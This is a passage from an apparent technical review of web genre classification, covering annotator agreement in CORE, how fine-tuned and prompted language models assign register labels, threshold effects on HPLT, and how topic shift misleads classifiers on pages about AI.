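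Agreement also varied widely between registers. Kappa was 0.86 for Interactive discussion and 0.82 for Lyrical, but 0.51 for Narrative, 0.37 for Informational description, 0.36 for Opinion and 0.26 for Informational persuasion. Coders would easily label a ballad about a ship's computer as Lyrical, but the thought experiment and the column on stop switches belong in the registers where they agreed least. The best subregister for the thought experiment is Persuasive article or essay, but no page in the corpus got four votes for that label and only 14 got three.

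### Mistakes or mixed pages

When annotators disagree about a page's genre, someone may have made a mistake, or the page may really be mixed. Before CORE, low agreement mainly led researchers to doubt whether people could identify web genres at all. Skantsi and Laippala recall that this doubt arose because annotators of three older collections agreed on less than 60% of randomly selected pages.

Biber and Egbert, two of the linguists behind CORE, argue that many splits between coders reflect mixed pages. Careless coding should have scattered the splits across all 28 possible pairs of the eight main registers, but only seven pairs appeared in more than 100 pages each. Narrative with Informational description accounted for 31% of the two-against-two splits, and Narrative with Opinion for 29%. One example from Biber and colleagues is a travel piece that recounts the writer's bicycle ride across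 northern England and describes the route for others who might try it. It would be hard to say that either pair of coders was wrong about that page. Laippala and colleagues add that linguistic studies have found features of several registers in the language of such pages.

The argument from pairs is good evidence against random clicking, but weaker evidence that the pages are mixed. The three registers that dominate the splits are also the three most common, as Egbert and colleagues acknowledge, so confusion of any kind would mostly be between them. Coders can also disagree systematically because two categories are hard to tell apart, even if no page belongs to both. Egbert and colleagues call this fuzziness, and cite an older study whose participants could not separate "personal website" from "welcome/homepage".

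Informational persuasion seems to be a fuzzy category within CORE itself. The team created it during the pilots for informative pages that also aim to persuade. Only 216 pages received four votes for it, while 4,506 received exactly one, and Egbert and colleagues concede that the distinction was not clear to the coders. Yet Opinion with Informational persuasion is one of the seven recurring pairs, and so counts as a hybrid. Pairings are less regular among subregisters, where Biber and colleagues counted 269 different two-against-two combinations, most of them rare.

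GINCO offers a more direct test, because its team re-examined the roughly 80 texts on which the annotators did not agree at all. Of these, 47% had features of many genres or of none, and 32% were something the guidelines did not yet cover. The other fifth or so had other causes, including plain mistakes. The sample is small and the team was judging its own disagreements, but the result suggests that when the annotators are experts, the pages and the scheme cause more disagreement than carelessness does.

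Even if most splits do come from mixed pages, four votes are a poor test of any one page. Take a page that is exactly half narrative and half opinion, and assume that each coder is equally likely to choose either. The chance of a two-against-two vote is

$$\binom{4}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{6}{16} = 37.5\%.$$

Coders would split three to one or agree unanimously on the other 62.5% of such pages, which would then get one label and count toward the 69%. If each coder had a one-in-five chance of mistaking a plain news report for opinion, they would split two to two on it about 15% of the time, and it would get the same two labels as the mixed page. CORE's hybrids therefore probably include some plain pages, and its single-label pages probably include many mixed ones.

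The share of hybrid pages on the web is hard to state because it depends on which pages count as hybrids. Henriksson and colleagues, citing Biber and Egbert, put it at up to 25% of web documents. In CORE, coders split two against two on 12% of pages. Adding the three-way combinations that occurred on more than 100 pages brings the total to 28%, but under the two-coder rule those pages have only one main register.

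Hybrids also differ in how they combine genres. Henriksson and colleagues reproduce a page from a Swedish food blog that begins with the author's breakfast before a berry-picking trip and ends with a recipe for scrambled eggs. One could split that page in two and label each half correctly. Other pages, such as narrative blogs full of opinion, mix their purposes throughout and can't be split this way. The column on stop switches is one of these, since it mentions the freight company only to argue for a law.

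### Removing the uncertain pages

Henriksson and colleagues also used a classifier to find uncertain labels. They divided their labelled pages into five parts and predicted the labels of each part with a classifier trained on the other four. A program called Cleanlab then flagged the pages where the prediction and the human label differed strongly. With those pages removed, F1 rose from 79% to over 90%. Several models of different sizes and designs had all stalled near 80%, so the team concluded that the ambiguity of web registers, rather than the models, limits performance.

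The experiment shows that the classifier's errors are concentrated in a particular set of pages, and that its labels for the others closely match the human ones. But Cleanlab selects pages for much the same disagreement between classifier and human labels that lowers F1, so removing those pages from a test set will raise the score whatever made them difficult. The 79% was the team's best result on the standard test set with nothing removed, which means the higher figure must come from a test set that they had also pruned.

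The result also does not show whether the removed pages were mixed or mislabelled, because Cleanlab flags both in the same way. It would also flag a page that people had labelled correctly but the classifier had misclassified, which could easily happen to the dated scenario. Developers cannot repeat the procedure on a web crawl, because it needs human labels to compare with the predictions. An F1 above 90% is weak evidence of how well the same classifier would do on pages that nobody has checked.

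The model that averaged 79% was trained only on pages with a single register, although the test set included hybrids. With hybrids in the training data as well, the average was 77%. Henriksson and colleagues also found that it was harder to recognise whether a page is a hybrid than to name a hybrid's registers. This would be expected if the hybrid label depends partly on chance in the four votes, because two pages with the same balance of story and opinion can then have different labels in the training data, with nothing in their text to explain the difference.

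## How trained classifiers assign genre to web pages

A genre classifier trained on a labelled collection such as CORE can assign genres to unlabelled pages. Most current classifiers are pretrained language models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on the labelled pages. Because the model has already learned from ordinary text during pretraining, fine-tuning takes fairly few examples. Henriksson and colleagues report that scores for Finnish were high after only 1,000 labelled pages, and that gains on CORE slow down after 5,000 pages and stop after 10,000.

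### From text to labels

The multilingual classifier that Henriksson and colleagues built is a convenient example because the compilers of HPLT have run it over their crawled text. It adapts XLM-R Large, a model with 561 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that was pretrained on Common Crawl text in 100 languages. Suppose sample page 5, the scenario with headings from March 2028 to January 2030, is 3,000 words long and goes into this classifier as plain text.

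XLM-R accepts at most 512 tokens, so the program discards the rest of any longer text. The limit reduces computation, because models of this type relate every token to every other one, and a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. In CORE, 512 tokens came to about 330 words with the tokeniser of BERT, an earlier model of the same type. At that rate, the classifier gets roughly the first ninth of the scenario.

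The model then encodes the text by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passing the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's vector based on the others, so "stop" gets different numbers in "an order to stop" and "a bus stop". After the last layer, one vector serves as a summary of the whole opening.

A small final layer, which fine-tuning adds, turns that vector into one score for each of the 25 labels:

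$$s_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}},$$

where $z_k$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, with separate weights for each label $k$. The formula squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, a sum of 0.75 becomes 0.68 and a sum of −0.66 becomes 0.34. Each label has its own score, so the 25 scores need not add up to 1, and a page can score high on several labels or on none.

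The weights come from training. For each labelled page, the training program adds up the penalties for the 25 labels. The penalty for a label is $-\ln s_k$ if people gave the page that label and $-\ln(1-s_k)$ if they did not. A score of 0.34 for News report adds a penalty of 1.08 if people called the page a news report and 0.42 if they did not. The program then changes the parameters slightly to reduce the total and repeats this with the next batch of pages.

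Finally, the threshold turns scores into labels. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, used a threshold of 0.4 for their published figures on HPLT v2. The scores in this table are invented to show how that threshold might affect the scenario's labels.

| Label | Invented score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 |
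|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 0.68 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Informational description | 0.36 | Yes | No | No |
| News report | 0.34 | Yes | No | No |
| Opinion | 0.21 | No | No | No |
| Narrative blog | 0.15 | No | No | No |
| Each of the other 20 labels | Below 0.10 | No | No | No |

At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier labels the scenario only as Narrative, the same label the fan fiction should get. With the same page and model, a threshold of 0.3 makes the scenario a hybrid of a news report and an informational page, and 0.7 leaves it with no label. Henriksson and colleagues tried every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the best micro F1. Common genres dominate micro F1, so a threshold that suits news reports may work poorly for rarer genres.

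The label Narrative alone covers many pages besides stories, and classifier errors add more, because any news report that the classifier fails to recognise as news gets the same label. In CORE, at least three coders agreed on 7,967 news reports but only 117 short stories. If a classifier missed 5% of those news reports, about 400 of them would be mixed in with the short stories and would outnumber them by more than three to one.

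### Several labels per page

Older genre classifiers usually gave each page one label, which is awkward for pages that mix genres. Laippala and colleagues tested that approach on CORE by treating every combination of labels as a separate class, so Narrative with Opinion was a different class from plain Narrative. This produced 460 classes for 48,452 pages. Since news reports alone take up thousands of pages, many combinations must have had only a handful of examples. The classifier also couldn't use pages labelled Narrative with Opinion to learn to recognise plain Narrative. Their best model, BERT Large, had an F1 score of 56%.

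A classifier that scores each label separately can treat a hybrid page as an example of both its registers. But F1 rose to only 58% when each page carried just its most specific labels. It reached 68% when Laippala and colleagues added the main label to the subregister, so that a news report was labelled both Narrative and News report.

Without the repetition, a news report labelled only News report counts in training as an example of something that is *not* Narrative. The classifier then has to learn that Narrative means "a narrative of no named kind", a category with few consistent features. In that setting, BERT Large had a precision of 68% but a recall of only 51%, so it missed nearly half of the right labels. Henriksson and colleagues tried a similar arrangement, with an explicit label for leftover narratives, and abandoned it because it performed much worse.

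Some of the gain probably comes from easier scoring, though. If each page has only its specific label, a classifier that mistakes a short story for a travel blog gets no credit. If the main label is repeated, the right answer is Narrative and Short story, the classifier's answer is Narrative and Travel blog, and half of it is correct. That partial credit doesn't help somebody looking for stories, because the classifier has still called this one a travel blog. Laippala and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra examples of each main register and to the structure that the repeated labels reveal, but their experiments don't show how much of the ten points comes from easier scoring.

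### Scores since 2016

In 2016, Biber and Egbert, who helped build CORE, made the first attempt to classify its pages automatically. Their program used a page's grammatical features to assign it a single register. Laippala and colleagues report precision of 34% and recall of 39.6% on a subset with 20 subregisters, and 26.9% and 28.6% on the full corpus.

In 2022 Laippala and colleagues compared newer methods on the same pages and labels. The simplest was fastText, which represents words, parts of words and short word sequences as vectors and feeds them to a linear classifier. It mostly ignores word order and needs little computing power. Its F1 score was 62%, ahead of a convolutional neural network, which picks up short local patterns, at 59%. BERT, which uses the context on both sides of each word, scored 67% in its 12-layer version and 68% in its 24-layer version. The larger BERT scored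 6 points higher than fastText, a smaller gain than the 10 points from repeating the main label.

Henriksson and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish together. On these five languages, the classifier averaged 79% when trained without hybrids and 77% when trained with them. On the other 11 languages in their corpora, for which it had no training pages, it averaged 66%, ranging from 51% for Japanese to 82% for Urdu.

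The classifier for the X-GENRE scheme has the highest reported score, an F1 of about 80%. Kuzman and colleagues built it by fine-tuning a smaller version of XLM-R on only about 1,700 pages from three collections, including CORE.

| Classifier | Labels | Test pages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biber and Egbert's, 2016 | CORE registers, one per page | Full CORE | Precision 26.9%, recall 28.6% |
| fastText, 2022 | All CORE labels, several per page | CORE, with hybrids | F1 62% |
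| BERT Large, 2022 | All CORE labels, several per page | CORE, with hybrids | F1 68% |
| X-GENRE classifier, 2023 | 9, one per page | Its three source collections, without hybrids | F1 about 80% |
| Multilingual XLM-R Large, 2026 version | 25, several per page | Five languages, with hybrids | F1 77%, or 79% if trained without hybrids |

Only the table's two rows from 2022 share a test, so the steady progress it suggests may be misleading. The other rows differ in the number of labels, the pages used and whether hard pages were kept. These differences can affect scores a lot. A 2021 study that left out the hybrids used a linear classifier, a much older and simpler kind of program than BERT, and reached 74.5% on 26 of CORE's subregisters, well above BERT's later 68%.

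The X-GENRE classifier's F1 score also varies widely with the test data. It was about 0.80 on held-out pages from the mixture it trained on and 0.91 on 100 Slovenian pages from GINCO, one of its training sources. On 100 English pages from a collection that was new to it, the score was 0.67. A developer who runs it over a crawl should expect a score closer to 0.67.

In a comparison by Kuzman and colleagues, X-GENRE scored 80% and a 47-label version of CORE scored 66%. Henriksson and colleagues attributed the 66% to the smaller model, the rule of one label per page and the many rare labels. To compare X-GENRE fairly with their own scheme, Multilingual CORE, they converted their labels to X-GENRE's and retrained their models on the same pages. The nine X-GENRE labels and the 25 Multilingual CORE labels both scored 77%.

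Classification of English pages has improved less than the averages suggest. When trained and tested only on English, XLM-R Large scores 74% with the 25 labels, while BERT scored 68% with roughly twice as many. Adding the other four languages to the training data lowers the English score to 72% but raises the scores for French, Swedish and Turkish. Henriksson and colleagues suspect that the English labels, which came from Mechanical Turk workers, are less consistent with the labels that experts gave to pages in the other languages.

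### Genres that classifiers find easy and hard

Because stories are rare, an average over all labels is a poor measure of how well a classifier identifies them. For individual registers, Laippala and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. The area is 100% for a perfect classifier. Random scores would give an area about equal to the label's share of the pages, so 90% is a much better result for a rare label than for a common one.

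BERT Large scored 90% or more on News report and Sports report, and on the main registers Narrative, Interactive discussion and Lyrical. It scored around 80% on discussion forums and encyclopedia articles. Scores were usually higher for registers with more training pages, but poems and TV scripts scored well although CORE has few of them, and Information blog scored badly although it is a common subregister. Even pages that the classifier rated highly as Information blog often turned out to be something else. Laippala and colleagues conclude that some registers have more distinctive language than others.

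Short story fell between these extremes. Its curve was clearly worse than the one for Lyrical, so precision dropped more as the selection took in more of the stories, but the classifier could still identify most of them. The curve is based on few pages. Laippala and colleagues kept 20% of CORE for testing, which is about 23 of the 117 pages that at least three coders called short stories, plus an unknown number that only two coders did. A few atypical stories could have changed the curve noticeably.

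Classifiers recognise fiction by its form, and some forms are much easier to recognise than others. A ballad about a ship's computer has line breaks and rhymes, and a screenplay has speakers' names and stage directions. A prose story about the same computer is harder to recognise because it is written in past-tense paragraphs, like a news report, a travel blog or a memoir.

How easily a classifier recognises literary forms also depends on its training collection. In the multilingual experiments, Lyrical and Spoken (which includes scripts) were the two lowest-scoring main registers. Nearly all examples of both came from the English pages. Models trained on only one smaller language did very poorly on these registers, and much better with English training data.

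Henriksson and colleagues also examined which words raised the scores. They trained many copies of the classifier on different parts of the data and kept the words that mattered consistently. For English discussion pages, these included "answers", "question", "thread" and "topic", and for Spoken they included "interview" and "speech". But they also included "cycling" for discussions and "philosophy" and "architecture" for Spoken. These three words name subjects, and they probably appeared because the training data happened to contain forums about bicycles and interviews with philosophers and architects.

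### What the opening gives away

Laippala and colleagues tested whether text beyond a page's first 512 tokens helps a classifier assign genre. They divided CORE's pages into blocks of 512 tokens. About 30% of the pages fitted into one block, and 6% needed ten or more. They trained and tested BERT on blocks from different positions, from the start of a page to its end.

The opening of a page predicted its register best. A model trained on openings performed almost 10% worse when tested on later parts of the same pages, and training on all blocks did not make up the difference. A second network that combined the scores for every block of a page, in order, had an F1 score of 66.6% on development data, no better than BERT with the first block alone.

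Newer models that accept longer texts have made little difference. Henriksson and colleagues fine-tuned BGE-M3 twice, with limits of 512 and 2,048 tokens, and the two versions averaged 76% and 77%. XLM-R Large also averaged 77%, using only the first 512 tokens.

Laippala and colleagues think that writers put the conventional signs of a genre near the start, where they help readers most. Recipes, song lyrics and sports reports, which have strong conventions, were among the easiest subregisters to recognise. But the coders may instead have judged pages by their openings, since they earned 11 cents a page and had little reason to read 3,000 words. The labels would then describe only the part they read. Laippala and colleagues consider this unlikely because the linear classifier of 2021 did well using the words of whole pages. This is weak evidence, since the study used only the clearer pages,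 whose endings probably resemble their beginnings.

The opening is enough to classify most pages, but a story that begins like a report can be misclassified. Suppose the scenario opens with a date, a company's name and two paragraphs about an announcement, and the characters start talking only after 400 words. The classifier receives only text that could have come from a news agency. Its score for News report might then be 0.80 instead of 0.34, and nothing later in the story can lower it. A note saying that the events are imaginary might lower the score if it were at the top of the page, but would make no difference at the foot.

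The classifier may also mistake a long magazine report for fiction, because the report may open with a scene and only later explain who did what. Running the classifier on every block could show where the genre changes, but its scores are less reliable on later blocks, so an apparent change from news to story could be real or an error.

### Language models as labellers

A developer can also skip fine-tuning and ask a general-purpose language model to identify a page's genre. Kuzman and colleagues did this in early 2023 with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They gave it the nine X-GENRE labels, told it that genre depends on a text's function, form and author's purpose, and asked for one label and an explanation. They did not define the labels or provide examples. For a page on installing shower cubicles, ChatGPT answered "Instruction" and cited the numbered steps and the commands.

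On 100 English pages that were new to both systems, ChatGPT had an F1 score of 0.74 and the fine-tuned X-GENRE classifier had 0.67. On 100 Slovenian pages, ChatGPT scored 0.75 and the classifier scored 0.91, but the classifier had been trained on other pages from the same collection. Translating the prompt into Slovenian lowered ChatGPT's score on those pages to 0.68.

The English result led Kuzman and colleagues to ask in their title whether manual annotation was coming to an end, but the evidence was weak. Only ChatGPT was right on 18 pages, and only the classifier was right on 13. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide nearly half the time. The scoring also slightly favoured ChatGPT, which occasionally gave two labels and was marked right if either matched. The two samples together contained only about one literary page, so the study does not show how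 well ChatGPT recognised stories.

Language models have improved a lot since then, and researchers now often use them for this kind of sorting as a preliminary step. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to sort a collection of articles into hard news, celebrity gossip, opinion and promotion, in order to separate the gossip from the hard news. As a check, two people independently labeled a sample of 400 articles. This was much easier than sorting the web, because nearly everything in the collection came from news and entertainment sites.

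Lai's main experiment shows a risk in asking a language model about genre and truth together. Four models judged whether articles were real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called real entertainment stories fake more often than real hard news, by 10.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 did so by 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the entertainment articles in the style of hard news changed little, so tone alone does not explain the gap. If a developer asked one of the affected models whether a page about AI was true, the answer could partly reflect the page's genre.

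Cost is the main obstacle to running a large model over a whole crawl. The common solution is distillation, in which a large model labels a sample of pages and a small one is trained to reproduce its labels. Wettig and colleagues did this for WebOrganizer. They used topic and format labels from Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, to train classifiers with 140 million, nearly 3,000 times fewer. People don't have to label pages by hand, and changing a category means changing a prompt and repeating the process. But the small classifier also learns the large model's systematic errors. If Llama mislabeled dated scenarios as essays, the classifier would learn to do the same, and a test against Llama's labels would count those errors as correct.

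Larger models are not necessarily better after fine-tuning. Henriksson and colleagues fine-tuned a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B, a text-generating model with 47 billion parameters. It averaged 74%, 3 points below XLM-R Large, and was by far the slowest model they timed.

### Labels on whole crawls

Several large collections now come with genre labels from such classifiers. In 2022, researchers at the University of Turku released Register Oscar, a version of the crawled collection OSCAR with register labels in 14 languages. Their classifier predicted only CORE's main registers, so a news report and a short story both appear as Narrative. The CLASSLA-web corpora, which cover South Slavic languages from Slovenian to Bulgarian, have X-GENRE labels that separate News from Prose/Lyrical, so users can search these corpora for stories directly.

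HPLT v2 is much larger, with 21 billion documents in 193 languages before its final cleaning. Burchell and colleagues ran the multilingual XLM-R classifier over all the text in languages it covers. This took 36,700 GPU hours, about a third of the project's total. The genre shares for English at the 0.4 threshold were as follows.

| Main register | Share of English documents |
|---|---|
| Informational description | 27.1% |
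| Narrative | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | 6.5% |
| Opinion | 5.4% |
| Machine-translated | 3.3% |
| How-to | 1.8% |
| Lyrical | 0.5% |
| Spoken | 0.2% |
| Multiple labels | 23.6% |
| No label | 2.5% |

The row for multiple labels presumably counts pages with more than one main register, since a subregister always comes with its main label. The classifier therefore labels nearly a quarter of the pages as hybrids. Many of these will be partly narrative, so the 18.1% share for narrative understates how much of the collection recounts events. The published shares do not separate stories from news, sport and blogs. A higher threshold would turn some hybrids into single-label pages and leave more pages with no label.

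These shares are based on the labels the classifier assigned, and nobody has published a check of those labels against human judgement on HPLT's own pages. The project's staff inspected samples by hand in 22 languages, but they were looking for pornography, unnatural text and pages in the wrong language. The 77% that Burchell and colleagues cite for the classifier was measured on its original test pages.

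Their pipeline also strips out menus, tables and readers' comments before labelling. The classifier therefore receives a news report without the comments under it, which probably makes labelling easier. The cleaned version of the collection drops any page shorter than 500 characters, which excludes very short stories.

Burchell and colleagues released the scores along with the labels, so users can set their own thresholds. Someone looking for fiction about AI could search the English text for AI terms, keep the pages with a high Narrative score and low scores for news, sport and narrative blogs, and read a sample to see how many are stories. HPLT v2 contains plenty of older fiction about robots but very little of the recent writing about AI agents, because it draws mostly on Internet Archive crawls from 2012 to 2020 and Common Crawl crawls from 2014 to 2022.

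## When the subject misleads the genre classifier

A genre classifier learns from labeled pages. Its training doesn't separate words typical of a genre from words typical of the subjects its examples happened to cover, so it uses both.

A genre classifier trained on CORE could mistake news about machines for fiction. *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar* (Laippala, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) used the 25,176 CORE pages on whose subregister at least three coders agreed. These include 183 short stories, a class that seems to include novels too. To take invented figures, if the word "robot" occurred in 20 of the stories and 10 of the news reports, two thirds of the stories and reports containing it would be stories, although reports outnumber stories by more than 40 to 1. Training would probably then give "robot" a weight in favour of fiction. That weight would also raise the classifier's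 score on held-out test pages, because they come from the same collection. But once newspapers began writing about robots every week, it would make the classifier more likely to label a true report of a disobedient machine as fiction.

Topic shift means applying a genre classifier to subjects that were rare or absent in its training data. In *Stable Classification of Text Genres*, Petrenz and Webber ran an early test of how it affects five published methods. According to Laippala and colleagues, the methods did markedly worse when the mix of topics changed.

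### Testing classifiers on an unfamiliar subject

In *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, Roussinov and Sharoff (2023) measured the effect of topic on newer genre classifiers. They collected 1.7 million English texts from six sources, each representing one genre: a newswire archive for news, partisan articles for argument, Stack Exchange for instructions, Wikipedia for information, blogs for personal writing and Amazon for reviews. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, scored each text on 25 topics such as sport, health and software.

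For every topic, Roussinov and Sharoff built two training sets of equal size, with the same number of texts in each genre. One set contained the texts that scored highest on the topic, and the other contained those that scored lowest. They tested a classifier trained on each set on the same 300 further texts per genre, all clearly about the topic. For sport, one classifier learned what a review or a news report looks like from texts about sport, and the other from texts unrelated to sport. To hide the layout of the six sources, the researchers used a 1,000-character window from a random place in each text and deleted numbers and punctuation.

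The table gives F1 scores averaged over the 25 topics. RoBERTa is a later model of the same type as BERT. The last column is for a remedy described below.

| Classifier | Training texts per genre | Trained on the test topic | Trained far from the test topic | The same, plus synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa Large | 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 65.1 |
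| RoBERTa Large | 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| BERT Large | 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| BERT Large | 100 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| BERT Large | 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 71.9 |

Taking the topic out of the training data lowered classifier scores by 16 to 30 points. People who labelled a sample of the texts scored 93%. The drop was smallest with 1,000 examples per genre, but CORE has only 183 clear short stories.

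Losses also varied widely by topic. With 1,000 texts per genre, RoBERTa lost only 2 points on geography (97.3 to 95.3) and 10 on science, but it fell from 96.0 to 62.3 on software and from 92.4 to 59.4 on international politics. A lot of writing about AI is about software or politics, so the loss on AI texts may be larger than the average.

The experiment is harsher than real life in one respect, because its off-topic sets contain the texts furthest from the topic, whereas an ordinary collection will usually have a few pages on most subjects. Each genre also came from a single source, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise sources instead of genres. For example, a classifier that recognises Amazon will do well on reviews. None of the six genres is fiction, so the numbers can't be applied to stories. But the experiment does show that even a model with many millions of parameters,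 fine-tuned on balanced data, can rely heavily on subject.

Roussinov and Sharoff generated the missing texts. For each genre, they fine-tuned a text generator on only the off-topic training texts to turn ten keywords into a document. They then gave each generator keywords from texts on the test topic. From the keywords of a reggae album review, for example, the generators produced a fake encyclopedia entry, a forum question and an argument. Many of the generated texts were close to gibberish, but they gave the classifier examples of the same subject in every genre, which weakens the link between subject and genre.

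The synthetic texts recovered 3 to 6 points, a tenth to a quarter of the loss. Texts generated without the topic keywords made no noticeable difference, and the gain vanished when the team shuffled the genre labels. The method lowered scores on some topics, with RoBERTa's falling from 93.8 to 88.5 on business. It also helped little when a topic had occurred almost entirely in one genre, as law had in news, because the generators for the other genres had almost no examples to learn from. The topic of AI could present the same problem. But today's language models write far better than the small generator used in 2023, and a developer could ask one for a news report, a short story and an essay about the same invented incident.

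### Telling a language model to ignore the subject

A general-purpose language model can classify genre without fine-tuning, but the examples in its prompt can also lead it to rely on topic. In a brief test, Roussinov and Sharoff gave ChatGPT five examples of each of two genres and asked which genre a new text belonged to. It was right 83% of the time when the examples shared the text's topic and 42% of the time when they didn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

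Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, repeated the test more carefully with six models, using the same corpus and 25 topics, with ten test texts per topic. The prompt called the two genres only "Class 1" and "Class 2", so each model had to work out the difference from the examples. The model first had to list at least three criteria that separated the classes, then apply them.

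The experiment compared three versions of the prompt. The basic one gave no guidance on the criteria. The second limited them to differences of genre or writing style, excluding topic and length. The third, with "detailed control", listed features to consider, such as formality, sentence structure, first or third person, citations and personal experiences, and ruled out any criterion that mentioned a subject. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

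| Model | Off-topic examples, basic prompt | Off-topic, told to ignore topic | Off-topic, detailed control | Same-topic examples, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.8 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72.0 | 77.2 | 78.4 | 85.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.6 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.8 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 64.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 71.2 |

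Detailed control closed a third of the gap for GPT-4o, nearly half for Claude 3 Opus and almost three quarters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose gap was already small. The weaker models gained 1 to 3 points, which is within the noise of a test with 250 answers. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 20 percentage points" comes from its other task, detecting machine-written text, while the best gain for genre was 7 points.

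Even these fractions may overstate the method's benefit, because the same-topic column uses the basic prompt. If detailed control also helps when the examples share the topic, the remaining gap is wider than it looks. When Roussinov and colleagues removed parts of the prompt for GPT-4o, dropping the list of stylistic features lowered the score most, from 76.0 to 72.8. Telling a model what to look at apparently helps more than telling it what to ignore.

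All six models are now well behind the best available, and the setup was demanding. A developer who asks a current model "Is this page a short story?" relies mainly on what the model already knows about short stories and much less on five examples. Topic shift should do less damage in that case, but this experiment doesn't show how much less.

### Words against grammar

A page's subject shows mostly in its vocabulary, so classifying on grammar might avoid the problem. Laippala and colleagues tried this on their clear CORE pages with a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature. One version used the words on the page, another used only grammatical tags such as past tense, first-person pronoun or question word, and a third used both. They trained and tested each version 100 times, drawing different pages each time but keeping the proportions of the 26 subregisters fixed.

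A classifier using only words reached an F1 of 70.8%, one using only grammar reached 59.9%, and one using both reached 74.5%. The combined classifier's results also varied less from run to run than those of the word-only one. Adding grammar to words therefore helps, but grammar alone is too inaccurate.

Adding grammar helped some subregisters much more than others, and the two that matter most for AI pages were at opposite ends of the range. The score for short stories rose by 10 points or more, while the score for news reports barely changed. Stories evidently have distinctive grammar, whereas news was already easy to identify from its vocabulary. Some of that vocabulary was topical. Past tense and reporting verbs were among the strongest features for news in all 100 runs, but "uk" made the list in 84 runs and "argentina" in 78. Laippala and colleagues think the less regular words are tied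 to particular news stories in the data.

That test of stability is limited because each of the 100 runs drew on pages from the same few weeks of Google searches in 2012. A feature can be reliable in every run and still fail on a subject that CORE barely contains.

### Which words XLM-R relies on

A fine-tuned language model has access to both words and grammar, and nobody chooses its features. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021) examines what XLM-R uses to assign CORE's eight main registers. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, estimates how much each word on a page contributed to a label's score. It moves in small steps from an empty input to the real one and adds up each word's effect along the way.

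They trained the classifier 100 times, each time on a random two-thirds of the data, and scored the words in the pages it classified correctly. They then averaged the scores for each register, discarding words that turned up in fewer than 60 of the runs. Many of the top words make sense, such as "recipe" and "tutorial" for How-to and "chorus" for Lyrical.

The list for Narrative mixes genre words with topic words. It includes "newswire", "afp" and "reuters", which are signs of a news agency and fair evidence of genre, but also "ufc", "bundesliga", "nba" and "kardashians", which are subjects that people reported on in 2012. Since "ufc", "bundesliga" and "nba" came up in all 100 runs, regular appearance does not separate genre words from topic words here, contrary to what "uk" and "argentina" seemed to suggest.

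Because news far outnumbers stories under Narrative, the list doesn't show what makes XLM-R recognise a story. A developer also can't rely on the method to explain one puzzling page. *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (2022) warns that explanations of single predictions are prone to noise, so its method averages over many.

### Why subject stands out

WebOrganizer may help explain why classifiers use topic as a shortcut. As the first section mentioned, Wettig and colleagues clustered similar pages, using an embedding model that turns each page into a vector so that similar pages lie close together. The clusters followed topic far more than format (a normalised mutual information of 0.46 against 0.13). Using 576 clusters instead of 24 didn't bring out the formats either, and changed the figures by no more than 0.03.

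WebOrganizer fine-tuned its format classifier from the same embedding model, so training started from vectors that differed most by subject. The vectors also encode genre, or the classifier could not have learned it, but less strongly. When training examples are few or unbalanced, the classifier is likely to rely on subject rather than genre.

Wettig and colleagues tried to keep subject out of the training labels. They prompted Llama to judge format, not topic, and to avoid shortcuts such as word overlap, noting that a research paper about legal issues is not a legal notice. They also supplied five worked examples, chosen because the right category was easy to mistake. This resembles detailed control, applied earlier, when the labels are made. The prompt does not determine what the small classifier then learns about subject from the 80,000 labelled pages.

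### What to expect for pages about AI

CORE's English pages date from late 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, so a classifier trained on them has had few examples of news reports about software disobeying people. XLM-R's pretraining data includes later text, which should help it relate new expressions to familiar ones, but its English genre labels still come from the 2012 pages. The predictions below are based on the experiments above and have not been tested on AI pages.

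The news report on the freight company (page 1) will most likely get the right label, but with a lower score than a report on a football match or an election would get. The quoted spokeswoman, the named day and the past tense all favour news. The phrase "purchasing agent", which in 2012 meant a person, might too. But the page lacks the familiar vocabulary of news, such as places, politicians and leagues, on which the News label partly depends. The lower score matters in the 25-label scheme used for HPLT. If News report falls below Burchell and colleagues' threshold of 0.4 while Narrative stays above it, the page gets the same label as the fan fiction. With X-GENRE the mistake would have to be bigger, with the page labelled Prose/Lyrical, and a headline about a "rogue robot" would make that more likely.

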